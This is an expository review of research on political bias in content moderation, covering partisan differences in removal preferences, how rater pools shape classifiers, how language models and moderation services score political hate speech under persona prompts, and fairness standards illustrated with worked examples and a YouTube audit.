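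The two teams reached very different estimates of how much moderation Americans want. Fewer than 30% of Pradel and colleagues' participants would have suspended an account for threatening an LGBTQ person. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, 64% to 85% would have suspended or banned an account for violent posts, depending on the participant's party. Solomon and colleagues take this as evidence that people give more protection to groups defined by traits such as race.

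The form of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Participants who could choose only one response had to pick between removing a post and suspending its author, whereas Solomon and colleagues asked about the two separately. The posts also differed in severity, since a call to shoot people is worse than a threat to punch them. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many ordinary comments the public wants removed.

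### False headlines and the value of free speech

People can agree about what is wrong with a post and still disagree about removing it. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, studied misinformation, which need not offend anybody, but their method separates three causes of disagreement that could also affect judgments of offensive comments. Partisans might disagree about what is false (a "fact gap"), want to keep falsehoods that help their own party ("party promotion"), or differ over whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all (a "preference gap").

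In the summer of 2021, 1,120 Democrats and Republicans each saw two false political headlines, one favouring each party. The survey told them that fact-checkers had established that the headlines were false. The table gives the probability that a participant wanted a headline removed:

| | Headline favours own party | Headline favours the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Republicans | 0.34 | 0.34 |

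For headlines that favoured the other party, Democrats had a 0.75 probability of wanting removal and Republicans 0.34, a preference gap of 0.41. Democrats' probability fell to 0.64 when the headline favoured their own party, so party promotion among them was 0.11. Among Republicans it was zero. Republicans were also more likely to consider removal censorship, with a probability of 0.65 against 0.29 for Democrats.

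Some participants didn't believe the fact-checkers and rated about 20% of the headlines as accurate. When Appel and colleagues counted only people who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Beliefs about accuracy did more to explain Democrats' greater leniency towards headlines that helped their own side, accounting for about 62% of it by the researchers' estimate.

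The preference gap may not be permanent. Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. Party leaders have since changed how they talk about moderation, and their supporters may have followed them.

Evidence from outside the United States also suggests that views on free speech matter. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (2026) reports a survey of 13,475 people in ten countries. Everyone read a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and said they should be punished. The researchers based the post on an example violation in X's rules and varied only whether it attacked them for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

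Overall, 72.4% wanted the post removed or the account suspended, and the share ranged from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France. People on the left were more likely to want this in eight of the ten countries, though not in Slovakia or South Africa. In countries with a clear divide, the gap between people near the two ends of the political scale ranged from 14 points in France to 24 in the United Kingdom.

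In all ten countries, people who put preventing harm ahead of free speech were more likely to want removal. The gap between people near the harm-prevention end of the scale and those near the free-speech end ranged from 11 points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States. Among those who prioritized preventing harm, support for removal was high whatever their ideology. This result is somewhat expected, because asking people whether preventing harm matters more than free speech is close to asking them whether a platform should remove harmful posts. Still, it suggests that two people with the same politics can want very different amounts of moderation.

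### Why loyalty affects offence more than removal

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in Hong Kong, where Liang and Zhang found that partisans rated the same words as much more uncivil when the words attacked their own camp. One possible reason is that party loyalty affects judgments of severe hate speech less than judgments of ordinary political abuse. This may explain the results on race, but not why Pradel and colleagues found only limited favouritism when posts were merely rude about Democrats or Republicans.

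Another possibility is that people share priorities but have different thresholds. That explains why Democrats remove more posts of most kinds, but not why each side in Hong Kong judged attacks on itself more harshly. A person with a low threshold should be harsher about attacks on everybody.

High thresholds for removal could nevertheless hide that bias. In Liang and Zhang's first experiment, the predicted incivility of the same abuse was 5.22 out of 7 when it targeted the reader's own camp and 3.90 when it targeted the other. A reader who would remove comments rated 5 or more would delete the first and keep the second, but a reader with a threshold of 6 would keep both. The bias affects removal only when the threshold falls between the two ratings. If most people reserve removal for extreme comments, they can be strongly biased about what is uncivil and still treat both sides alike when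 deciding what to delete.

People may also be fair in surveys because nothing is at stake. In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues told participants that their decisions would have real effects. In the first of three studies, 223 Americans with a position on abortion helped moderate what they believed was a new blog, whose administrator would delete every comment they flagged. They flagged 25.6% of the comments that opposed their position and 20.4% of those that supported it.

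The 5-point difference came mainly from people whose views on abortion were central to their identity. Those who scored high on a measure of this flagged about 30% of opposing comments and 16% of supportive ones, while those who scored low flagged about 21% of each. Across the three studies, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that participants selectively removed opposing comments, even courteous ones.

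In the first study, the comments against abortion rights seem to have been milder than those in favour. Two-thirds of the participants supported abortion rights, so most people's opponents were relatively polite, and the overall gap probably understates the bias. Participants also flagged 34% of the comments that had nothing to do with abortion, perhaps because they were off topic, so offence was probably not their only reason for wanting comments removed.

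This is good evidence that some people use moderation against their opponents, but weak evidence that they do so because the stakes are real. Ashokkumar and colleagues had no comparison group that made the same decisions hypothetically. The comments they used also argued about a divisive issue, while those in the hate speech surveys attacked groups of people. To test the effect of stakes, researchers would have to show all participants the same comments and tell only half the participants that their decisions would count.

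High thresholds seem the most plausible explanation, since they can account for both strong bias in ratings of incivility and weak favouritism in decisions about removal. But this is an inference from separate studies that used different comments. Munzert and colleagues asked the same people about hatefulness and sanctions, and found that broadly the same features of a post influenced both answers.

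### Training on "offensive" and acting on "remove"

A platform that trains a classifier on raters' answers to "Is this offensive?" and deletes whatever it flags will probably delete far more than the raters want. Suppose raters find 100 of 1,000 comments offensive and want 20 of them removed, about the same proportion as in VOICED. Even a classifier that matched their judgments of offence perfectly would delete 80 comments that they would have kept.

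Raising the classifier's threshold would help only if the comments people most want removed got the highest scores. A classifier trained on majority votes predicts how likely a comment is to be labelled offensive, not how severe it is. A swear word that nearly everyone finds slightly offensive could therefore score higher than a veiled threat that only some raters recognise.

Asking whether a comment breaks a rule is closer to the decision a platform has to make, and it also changes people's answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of labelling 2,000 short texts under an invented policy for online comments. One group of raters, who did not see the policy, said whether each of three features was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group read the policy and said whether the text broke it. Twenty people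 in each group judged every text.

Raters who only described the comments gave answers that implied more violations than direct judgments of the rule did, but the average difference was less than 8 percentage points, and the two groups differed significantly on only 3.5% of comments. For photographs of school meals, judged under a nutrition policy, the groups differed significantly on 37.8%. In all four settings that Balagopalan and colleagues studied, models trained on the descriptions predicted more violations than people who judged the rule directly found. For comments, however, the gap between describing a feature and finding a violation seems much smaller than the gap between taking offence and wanting removal.

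A platform could instead ask raters whether it should remove each comment, but their politics would then affect how much it deletes. In the VOICED pilot, 74% of the raters who were Democrats or Republicans were Democrats. If Democrats are 24.9 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove dehumanising posts, as in Solomon and colleagues' experiment, the average removal rate would be about 6 points higher with that pool than with an evenly split one ((0.74 − 0.50) × 24.9). Attacks on racial groups would be removed more often whichever party their author belonged to, but for posts like the one about gay couples in films, the extra removals would mainly be of conservative opinions.

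## How classifiers and language models judge political comments

A politically unbalanced pool of raters leads to unbalanced removal of comments only if the software learns the raters' political leanings. Trained classifiers can learn them from the raters' labels. Language models can judge a comment without labels made for the task, but they may acquire a political lean from the text and human feedback that companies train them on. Researchers have also tested how much a language model's judgments change with persona prompts, which tell it to judge as a described person would.

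### How a vote becomes a rule

In a hypothetical pool, three-quarters of the raters are on the left and one-quarter on the right, close to the split between Democrats and Republicans in the VOICED pilot. They judge polite attacks on the left or the right that differ only in the target's name. In this example, 80% of raters would object to attacks on their own side and 10% to attacks on the other side.

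A randomly chosen rater objects to an attack on the left with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, and to an attack on the right with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275. If five raters judge each comment and the majority decides, they label 72% of attacks on the left "offensive", but only 13% of attacks on the right.

Four in five right-wing raters objected to attacks on their side, yet the vote gave most of those attacks the same label as a comment that nobody minded. A classifier trained on these labels can't recover the right-wing raters' view, because the labels don't include the individual votes.

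Binns and colleagues trained a simple kind of classifier, called logistic regression, which gives each word or two-word phrase a weight and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x measures how prominent a word or phrase is in the comment, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. In this example the target's name is the only clue, so training gives the left's name a weight about 2.9 higher than the right's. Attacks on the left then score 0.72 and attacks on the right score 0.13, so a site that removes everything above 0.5 deletes every polite attack on the left and none on the right.

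| | Attack on the left | Attack on the right | Either attack, evenly split pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater objects | 62.5% | 27.5% | 45% |
| The majority label is "offensive" | 72% | 13% | 41% |
| The classifier flags it at a threshold of 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows that with an evenly split pool, the classifier treats the two sides alike but still does not reflect the minority view. It passes every attack, even though 80% of the people on the attacked side object.

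The partisan gap in this example is far larger than the gap the datasets show for a typical comment. If 30% of raters objected to attacks on their own side and 20% to attacks on the other, both kinds of attack would score well below 0.5 and would not be removed.

### What trained classifiers picked up

Binns and colleagues trained ten classifiers on men's toxicity ratings, ten on women's and ten on a mixture, then compared the weights they gave to words. The words most strongly linked to toxicity were largely the same for both sexes, though the men's classifiers tended to give them more weight. The men's and women's classifiers may have differed so little because real comments contain many clues besides the target's name, and raters may agree about the strongest ones. The mixed classifiers caught more toxic comments than either of the other groups, whoever had rated the test comments.

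Men's and women's average ratings also differed by only 0.043 points on a five-step scale. A larger disagreement, such as the one Liang and Zhang found over attacks on people's own political camp, would be more likely to affect what a classifier learns.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, studied whether people's opinions about a comment's target affect whether they label it hate speech. They asked 857 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate the typical member of each of eight groups on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. The groups included liberals, communists, women, Muslims and Jews. Participants then decided whether 56 disputed posts from Gab were hate speech.

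Participants marked posts about a group as hate speech more often when they thought the group was more intelligent. Each additional point on the eight-point scale was associated with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more from one end to the other. Partisans who think their opponents are stupid may therefore be less likely to recognize hate speech against them, but the analysis compared participants by their stereotypes, not their party.

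Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then trained BERT on the majority verdicts of trained raters for 27,665 Gab posts. They repeated this 100 times, each time testing the classifier on a different fifth of the posts. To measure stereotypes, they calculated how closely ordinary text associates each group's name with words for warmth and competence. The classifier was more likely both to flag harmless posts and to miss hateful ones when the posts mentioned groups that scored low on either measure. It wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexuals, but few that mentioned Buddhists.

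Raters had also disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores, so the majority labels for those posts were less reliable. But the labels may not have caused the errors, because BERT could have learned the stereotypes from the ordinary text it was trained on before the labeled posts.

In this earlier stage, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict words in a large collection of text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, measured language models' leanings on social and economic questions and then built hate-speech and misinformation detectors from the models. They found that the models had political leanings that reinforced the polarisation in their pretraining text, and that these biases carried over into the detectors. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content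 Moderation*, add that Feng and colleagues could steer a model towards a particular ideology with further pretraining. Even with a balanced pool of raters, a platform could therefore end up with a classifier that leans to one side.

Other errors arise because a classifier that scores only text has no information about who wrote it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examined three slurs that some members of the insulted groups use about themselves. For two of the three, raters were generally less likely to call a post hate speech if they assumed its author belonged to the group. Perspective's score for attacks on identity can't change with that assumption, and how far it differed from the raters' judgments varied by slur. Only six to nine people rated the posts for each slur, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Similar errors could occur with political insults that supporters adopt for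 themselves, such as "deplorables", Hillary Clinton's 2016 term for some of Donald Trump's supporters.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

The nine classifiers that Weerasooriya and colleagues ran on cable news comments often disagreed, and more recent systems do too. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven of the newer systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. Four were general language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. The other three were Perspective and OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services.

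Fasching and Lelkes generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with phrases such as "are evil" or "are a plague on society". Some also called for the group's exclusion or extermination. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences, so any difference between two groups' scores could come only from their names.

The table shows the average scores that six of the systems gave to sentences about two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1:

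| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores for "woke people" varied by 0.526 between systems, and scores for Christians by 0.382. The systems agreed most on a few severe slurs.

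These gaps somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a score doesn't mean the same thing in every system. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that Mistral's service flags anything above about 0.63, while OpenAI's flags anything above about 0.40. Even so, the average score for sentences about "woke people" was far above Mistral's threshold and barely above OpenAI's. A site that switched from Mistral's service to OpenAI's would probably keep many sentences it used to remove.

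All six systems in the table gave higher scores to attacks on Christians than to the same attacks on "woke people". Hate-speech policies usually protect religion but not political opinion, so this gap does not necessarily show a bias towards the right. The category averages follow the same pattern, at 0.82 for sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.74 for religion, but only 0.56 for ideology. Scores for political groups may also be lower because some of the phrases barely make sense when applied to them, such as "All woke people need to go back to where they came from".

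Fasching and Lelkes included Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives in their list of groups but did not compare the left with the right. Their sentences would suit that comparison well, because "All Democrats are evil" and "All Republicans are evil" differ only in the target.

When they tested compliments, they did find that a service could react to something other than hostile wording. Mistral's service gave an average score of 0.957 to positive sentences about "alt-right members", such as "All alt-right members are great people", while GPT-4o gave them 0. For positive sentences about white nationalists, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 and OpenAI's gave 0.02. These sentences insult nobody, so Mistral's service must have reacted to the group's name or to the writer's apparent support for it. Many people would want a site to remove praise for white nationalists, but a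 site that uses this service should know that it can flag a comment for its stance alone.

Prompt wording probably explains little of the disagreement. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each of the four language models gave nearly the same verdicts with every prompt (alpha above 0.9). These results don't show which system was right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' verdicts with people's. AI companies have since released several newer generations of these models, so the scores are better evidence of how much systems can differ than of how any current system behaves.

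*Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* compares human ratings with those of versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models' ratings closely followed people's on how insulting or humiliating a text was. For respect, sentiment and hate speech, however, the models' ratings tended to fall as people's rose. The models may have applied some rating scales in reverse, so this doesn't necessarily show that they judge hate differently. The agreement about insults is easier to interpret, and suggests that these models treat much the same wording as hostile as people do.

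### Judging as a left-wing or right-wing person

Civelli and colleagues tested whether a persona prompt changes a model's judgments. They began with 200,000 computer-generated descriptions of people, ranging from schoolteachers to political activists, according to the University of Queensland (2026). They had six language models take the Political Compass Test in the role of each person. The test has 62 statements and uses two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, they then selected 400 personas with extreme positions and had the model judge texts or memes in those roles.

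Personas hardly changed accuracy in detecting hate speech. On 10,000 texts about groups such as Muslims, women and White people, accuracy rose from 0.808 to 0.813 for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and from 0.780 to 0.783 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

Accuracy can stay the same while a model flags more or fewer texts. In the role of left-wing libertarians, the larger Llama flagged 36.7% of the texts, compared with 31.5% in the role of right-wing authoritarians. Its precision and recall imply that, in every 10,000 texts, it caught about 200 more hateful ones as a left-wing libertarian and wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones, so its accuracy was one percentage point lower. A company that checked only accuracy would see almost no change, although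 its site would be removing about 500 more texts in every 10,000.

Civelli and colleagues found much larger differences in 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human raters had labelled all of these posts hateful. The table shows the share that the larger Llama flagged, with odds ratios for both large models:

| Target | Llama 70B, left-wing personas | Llama 70B, right-wing personas | Odds ratio, Llama 70B | Odds ratio, Qwen 32B |
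|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 | 1.98 |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% | 1.78 | 1.63 |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 | 1.24 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 | 1.74 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For attacks on Republicans, the odds of a flag were 0.555 / 0.445 = 1.25 with left-wing personas and 0.680 / 0.320 = 2.13 with right-wing ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.59. A ratio below 1 means that a flag was more likely with right-wing personas than with left-wing ones, and a ratio above 1 means the reverse. Both large models flagged attacks on each side more often when given personas from that side.

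The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 behaved differently, flagging more attacks on every group when it played a left-wing person than when it played a right-wing person. For attacks on Republicans, the rates were 51.2% and 40.6%. The left-wing role seems to have made the model stricter in general rather than more protective of the left.

Strictness and loyalty can be separated with some arithmetic. If left-wing personas are stricter in general, they raise the share of flagged posts for both targets. If personas protect their own side, the left-wing ones raise it for attacks on Democrats and lower it for attacks on Republicans. The average of the two gaps therefore measures strictness, and half the difference between them measures loyalty. In percentage points:

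| Model | Left minus right, attacks on Democrats | Left minus right, attacks on Republicans | Strictness | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 13.3 | 10.6 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen 32B | 5.4 | −6.3 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 70B | 15.9 | −12.5 | 2 | 14 |

The two versions of Llama have the same design but different sizes, so size may explain why the larger one showed loyalty where the smaller one showed strictness. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a general rule, and Qwen's result may reflect its different design.

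These models' verdicts seem to divide by politics more than people's do. On the political posts, the average kappa between the larger Llama's personas was 0.583 when two personas came from the same quarter of the political compass and 0.414 when they came from different quarters, a gap of 0.17. Pandita and colleagues found a gap of only about 0.014 between parties in VOICED. However, the two studies used different comments and different measures, and Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme personas. On the 10,000 general texts, the gap between the same model's personas was only 0.04.

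Because human raters had labelled every political post hateful, the test also can't show how personas affect a model's judgment of harmless comments. A right-wing persona might make a model flag polite criticism of Republicans as well as hateful attacks on them. Flagging polite criticism would matter more to people who use a site for political argument.

### Personas that describe what offends them

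Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, found an even sharper divide. They had eight language models judge whether each of four personas would find each of 297 tweets about the 2020 US election offensive. The personas were a far-right conservative, a moderate conservative, a centrist and a left-wing progressive. The tweets were in English, Polish or Russian, and the persona's nationality matched the language.

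When DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether tweets were offensive, the correlation between the far-right and progressive personas' verdicts ranged from −0.37 to 0.01 (1 means identical verdicts, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). The far-right persona's verdicts were consistent across languages, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.93, so the divide wasn't random noise. The moderate conservative and centrist personas gave similar verdicts, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.85.

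Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-V3, a large model that answered without this step, gave similar verdicts for all four personas, and its lowest correlation was 0.41. Small models without reasoning also did poorly at telling the personas apart. Pihulski and Kocoń conclude that reasoning helps a model take on a political point of view.

Low correlations can make disagreement seem more common than it is. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts for the Polish moderate conservative and American progressive personas had a correlation of 0.27, but they matched on 54% of the tweets. Pihulski and Kocoń also asked each reasoning model the same question five times and discarded verdicts that split three to two, which removed about 9% of verdicts for the two large reasoning models. Discarding the least certain verdicts probably makes each persona look more consistent, and may make the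 personas look more distinct.

A more serious problem is that the persona descriptions partly specified what each persona would find offensive. One describes Linda Carter, a moderate conservative who "dislikes extreme rhetoric from both sides" and might object to vulgar or conspiratorial tweets, even from the right. A model that flags a vulgar right-wing tweet on her behalf is following the description, which doesn't require predicting how moderate conservatives actually react. A reasoning model may separate the personas better simply because it works through such instructions more carefully.

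The results also don't show whether real people would agree with these verdicts. Five human raters had judged each tweet in the original dataset, but Pihulski and Kocoń did not use their labels, which would be little help anyway unless the raters' politics were known. In VOICED, Democrats and Republicans agreed far more about general comments than the far-right and progressive personas did about the tweets. However, the two results are hard to compare, because most Republicans aren't on the far right and the tweets were all about an election.

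The personas in Civelli and colleagues' experiment are less open to this objection, because nobody wrote them to describe what offends people. Still, a description of a political activist may reveal which groups that person would defend. Together, the two studies make it likely that large models can take a side when told to, but neither shows that the models then judge comments as that side's supporters would.

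### Restricted and unrestricted models

Companies train most language models to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language, and other developers publish "uncensored" versions with little of this safety training. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared how well the two kinds detect hate speech. They gave the models political personas and tested them on explicit and implied hate speech.

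The restricted models were more accurate than the uncensored ones in this test, although some people regard uncensored models as more objective because they don't apply a company's idea of what is acceptable. Strict accuracy was 69.0% for the restricted models and 64.1% for the uncensored ones. In the 2025 version of the paper, Selvaganapathy and Nasim had reported 78.7% for the restricted models, so the advantage shrank from 14.6 percentage points to 4.9.

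Personas also influenced the restricted models less. This would protect a site from an operator who writes a slanted prompt, but it could also make a model's existing lean harder to correct. Selvaganapathy and Nasim caution that they compared models as people use them. Such models can differ in more than their safety training, so the results don't show that safety training caused the smaller influence of personas.

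All the models had trouble with irony, which is common in political comments. They were also overconfident, and their reported certainty was unreliable. This undermines a common safeguard, in which software decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a human reviewer. Suppose a site lets a model decide alone whenever its reported certainty is at least 95%, expecting no more than one error in twenty. If the reported certainty were that high for nearly every comment and the model was right 69% of the time, almost one decision in three would be wrong, and reviewers would see very few of the errors.

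### A default lean and an assigned one

A persona prompt assigns a political side to a model, but a model may also have a default lean that affects its answers without such a prompt. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues measured both in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026). They gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details for each condition.

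Most of the models leaned left on economic questions and libertarian on social ones, and the larger ones did so more consistently. In the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, 71% of answers to economic questions were left-leaning and 70% of answers to social questions were libertarian. In the smallest, with 1 billion, both figures were 50%, the same as for random answers. Random answers average out at the centre of the compass, so a model can appear moderate even if its answers don't depend on the questions.

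When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, its answers became milder but leaned in much the same direction. The share of strong answers to economic questions fell from 61% to 21%, while the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. On social questions, the share of libertarian answers was almost unchanged, at 71%. An instruction to be neutral may therefore hide a model's default lean without removing most of it.

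The questionnaire is a crude measure, however. Changing the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, and the phrasing of the instructions also affected it. A political lean on a questionnaire also doesn't have to affect moderation, since somebody can favour higher taxes and still judge insults to both parties by the same standard.

Debevc and colleagues had language models look for hate speech in 13,320 texts about ten groups, such as Jews, Christians, men and LGBT+ people. Political personas had modest effects compared with model size and the group under attack, and a persona's place on the political compass did not simply predict its bias. This agrees with the small effects Civelli and colleagues found for hate speech in general. It doesn't contradict the large effects they found for attacks on Democrats and Republicans, because none of the ten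 groups was political.

The model's default lean is what matters for most deployed moderation, because a platform normally gives the model a policy and a comment without asking it to judge as a conservative or a progressive. If the model flags "Democrats are idiots" more readily than "Republicans are idiots", the difference comes from its training or the policy, and it affects everyone who uses the site. Persona prompts matter when someone supplies a political identity. For example, a site might let users filter comments according to their own politics, or a company with too few Republican raters might use a model to simulate more.

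In their persona experiments, Civelli and colleagues report accuracy without a persona for hate speech in general, but for political targets they compare only left-wing and right-wing personas. Their data therefore don't show whether the larger Llama, by default, would judge attacks on the two parties more like its left-wing personas or its right-wing ones.

The models in all these studies are also well behind the best ones available in December 2026. Even the most recent study, by Debevc and colleagues, used fairly small open models from 2025. In the earlier experiments, the larger of two Llama models favoured its assigned side more strongly, and reasoning models distinguished best between political personas. The leading models are now large and can reason at length, so they will probably follow a political persona at least as closely. How they treat the two parties by default is harder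 to predict, because neither size nor reasoning would obviously make a model favour one of them.

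## When unequal removal of left and right comments counts as bias

If a site removes more right-wing comments than left-wing ones, its software or moderators may favour the left, or right-wing users may break its rules more often. Removal rates alone can't show which is correct. Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions have proposed several standards of equal treatment, and the same removals can meet one standard while failing another.

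### Equal rates, or equal rates for similar comments

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, apply two of these standards to political comments. Independence requires a site to remove the same share of each side's comments:

P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)

P(removed | left) is the probability that the site removes a left-wing comment. Separation requires equal rates only among comments that are alike in every respect that could justify removal:

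P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J), for every value of J

J stands for the features that could justify removal, such as hate speech. In the simplest case, J is the comment's true label, "violation" or "not a violation". A site then meets the standard if it removes the same share of left violations as right violations, and the same share of acceptable left comments as acceptable right comments.

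Suppose a site receives 10,000 left-wing and 10,000 right-wing comments. Raters call 1,000 of the left-wing comments and 1,500 of the right-wing comments violations. The site's classifier removes 80% of the violations and 5% of the other comments from each side.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, according to the raters | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Violations removed | 800 | 1,200 |
| Other comments removed | 450 of 9,000 | 425 of 8,500 |
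| Total removed | 1,250 | 1,625 |
| Share of all comments removed | 12.5% | 16.25% |

The classifier satisfies separation because it removes the same share of violations from each side and the same share of acceptable comments from each side. But it fails independence because the site removes 375 more comments from the right.

No change to the classifier's accuracy would fix this without breaking separation. Each side's removal rate depends on the share of its comments that are violations (v), the share of violations that the classifier removes (c) and the share of other comments that it removes (f):

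removal rate = v × c + (1 − v) × f

If c and f are the same for both sides, the difference between the removal rates is:

(c − f) × (v for the right − v for the left) = (0.80 − 0.05) × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.0375

This is the gap of 3.75 percentage points in the table. It disappears only if both sides break the rules equally often or the classifier is no more likely to remove a comment that breaks the rules than one that doesn't.

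To satisfy independence, the site could keep 375 of the right-wing comments it now removes, or remove 375 more left-wing ones. Only 200 left-wing violations are still on the site, so the second option would remove at least 175 comments that the raters considered acceptable. Jiang and colleagues therefore think independence may be the wrong goal if one side's comments are more toxic, because moderation is meant to respond to toxicity.

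One advantage of independence is that an auditor who knows which side each comment is on can check it without deciding which comments deserved removal. Checking separation requires that decision, which raters' politics can affect.

### The same removals with different labels

Suppose a second pool of raters, with a different political make-up, reviews the same 20,000 comments and decides that 500 of the 1,500 right-wing comments labelled as violations are not violations. These 500 might be civil but contentious opinions, like the post about gay couples in films that divided Democrats and Republicans in Pradel and colleagues' experiment.

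If the classifier removed 80% of these 500 comments, as it did with the other violations, it removed 400. According to the second pool, all 400 were wrongful removals. Together with the original 425, that makes 825 wrongful removals among 9,000 acceptable right-wing comments, or 9.2%. The rate for the left is still 5%, so separation now fails, although the classifier has removed the same comments as before.

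Other pools would reach other verdicts on the same removals:

| Whose labels the auditor uses | Left violations removed | Right violations removed | Acceptable left comments removed | Acceptable right comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original pool | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| A pool that rejects 500 right-wing violations | 80% | 80% | 5% | 9.2% |
| A pool that finds 500 more left-wing violations | 55% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
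| A pool that rejects a third of each side's violations | 80% | 80% | 7.7% | 9.2% |

The pool in the third row objects to 500 left-wing comments that the original raters passed. The classifier removed only 5% of them, so it now seems to miss nearly half of the left's violations. The pool in the last row is more lenient than the original one, but equally lenient to both sides. Even so, the right has a slightly higher rate of wrongful removal, because more of its comments were violations under the original, stricter standard. A disagreement about how strict to be can therefore cause a small failure of separation even when nobody favours either side.

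Separation can reveal a classifier's bias only relative to the labels, so it is a sound test of political bias only if the labels themselves are politically unbiased. A classifier that matched its raters perfectly would remove every comment they called a violation and no others, on both sides, so it would pass the test however partisan the raters were. A company that trains and tests a classifier on labels from the same pool of raters could easily mistake a pass for evidence of neutrality.

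A politically balanced pool wouldn't settle every dispute about labels either. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared how often different groups wanted the same comments removed, controlling for age, education and political affiliation. The predicted probability of wanting a comment removed was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men, and 0.39 for Asian, 0.35 for Black and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. Women and Asian participants did not find the comments more toxic than others did, so the differences came partly from views on what a site should do about toxic comments. The gap between women and men is small, but two pools with the same party balance could still produce somewhat different labels.

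### An audit of YouTube

In *Bias Misperceived* (2019), Jiang, Robertson and Wilson tested whether YouTube moderation treated left and right differently. They collected 84,068 comments on 258 videos in January 2018 and found in June that about 3.2% had disappeared. They classified each video as left-leaning or right-leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter were more likely to share its publisher's website.

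Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared 79% more often than those under left-leaning ones. But they also contained more swearing, and the videos themselves had more dislikes and were more likely to contain claims that fact-checkers had judged false. Jiang and colleagues wanted to compare comments that were similar in all these respects. Exact matches are hard to find when there are many features, so they combined the features into a propensity score:

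ps(J) = P(right-leaning video | J)

A comment that swears, under a much-disliked video with a false claim, gets a high score because such comments are more common under right-leaning videos. Jiang and colleagues matched each comment with the two comments from the other side that had the closest scores, then compared how often they disappeared. They used the same method to study three other features of the videos:

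| Comments | Disappeared, raw | Disappeared, after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning video | 2.35% | 2.51% |
| Right-leaning video | 4.20% | 2.52% |
| Politically central channel | 2.14% | 2.36% |
| Politically extreme channel | 3.65% | 3.57% |
| True video | 1.92% | 1.17% |
| False video | 3.42% | 3.32% |
| Posted before a fact-check | 2.73% | 2.87% |
| Posted after a fact-check | 4.20% | 3.54% |

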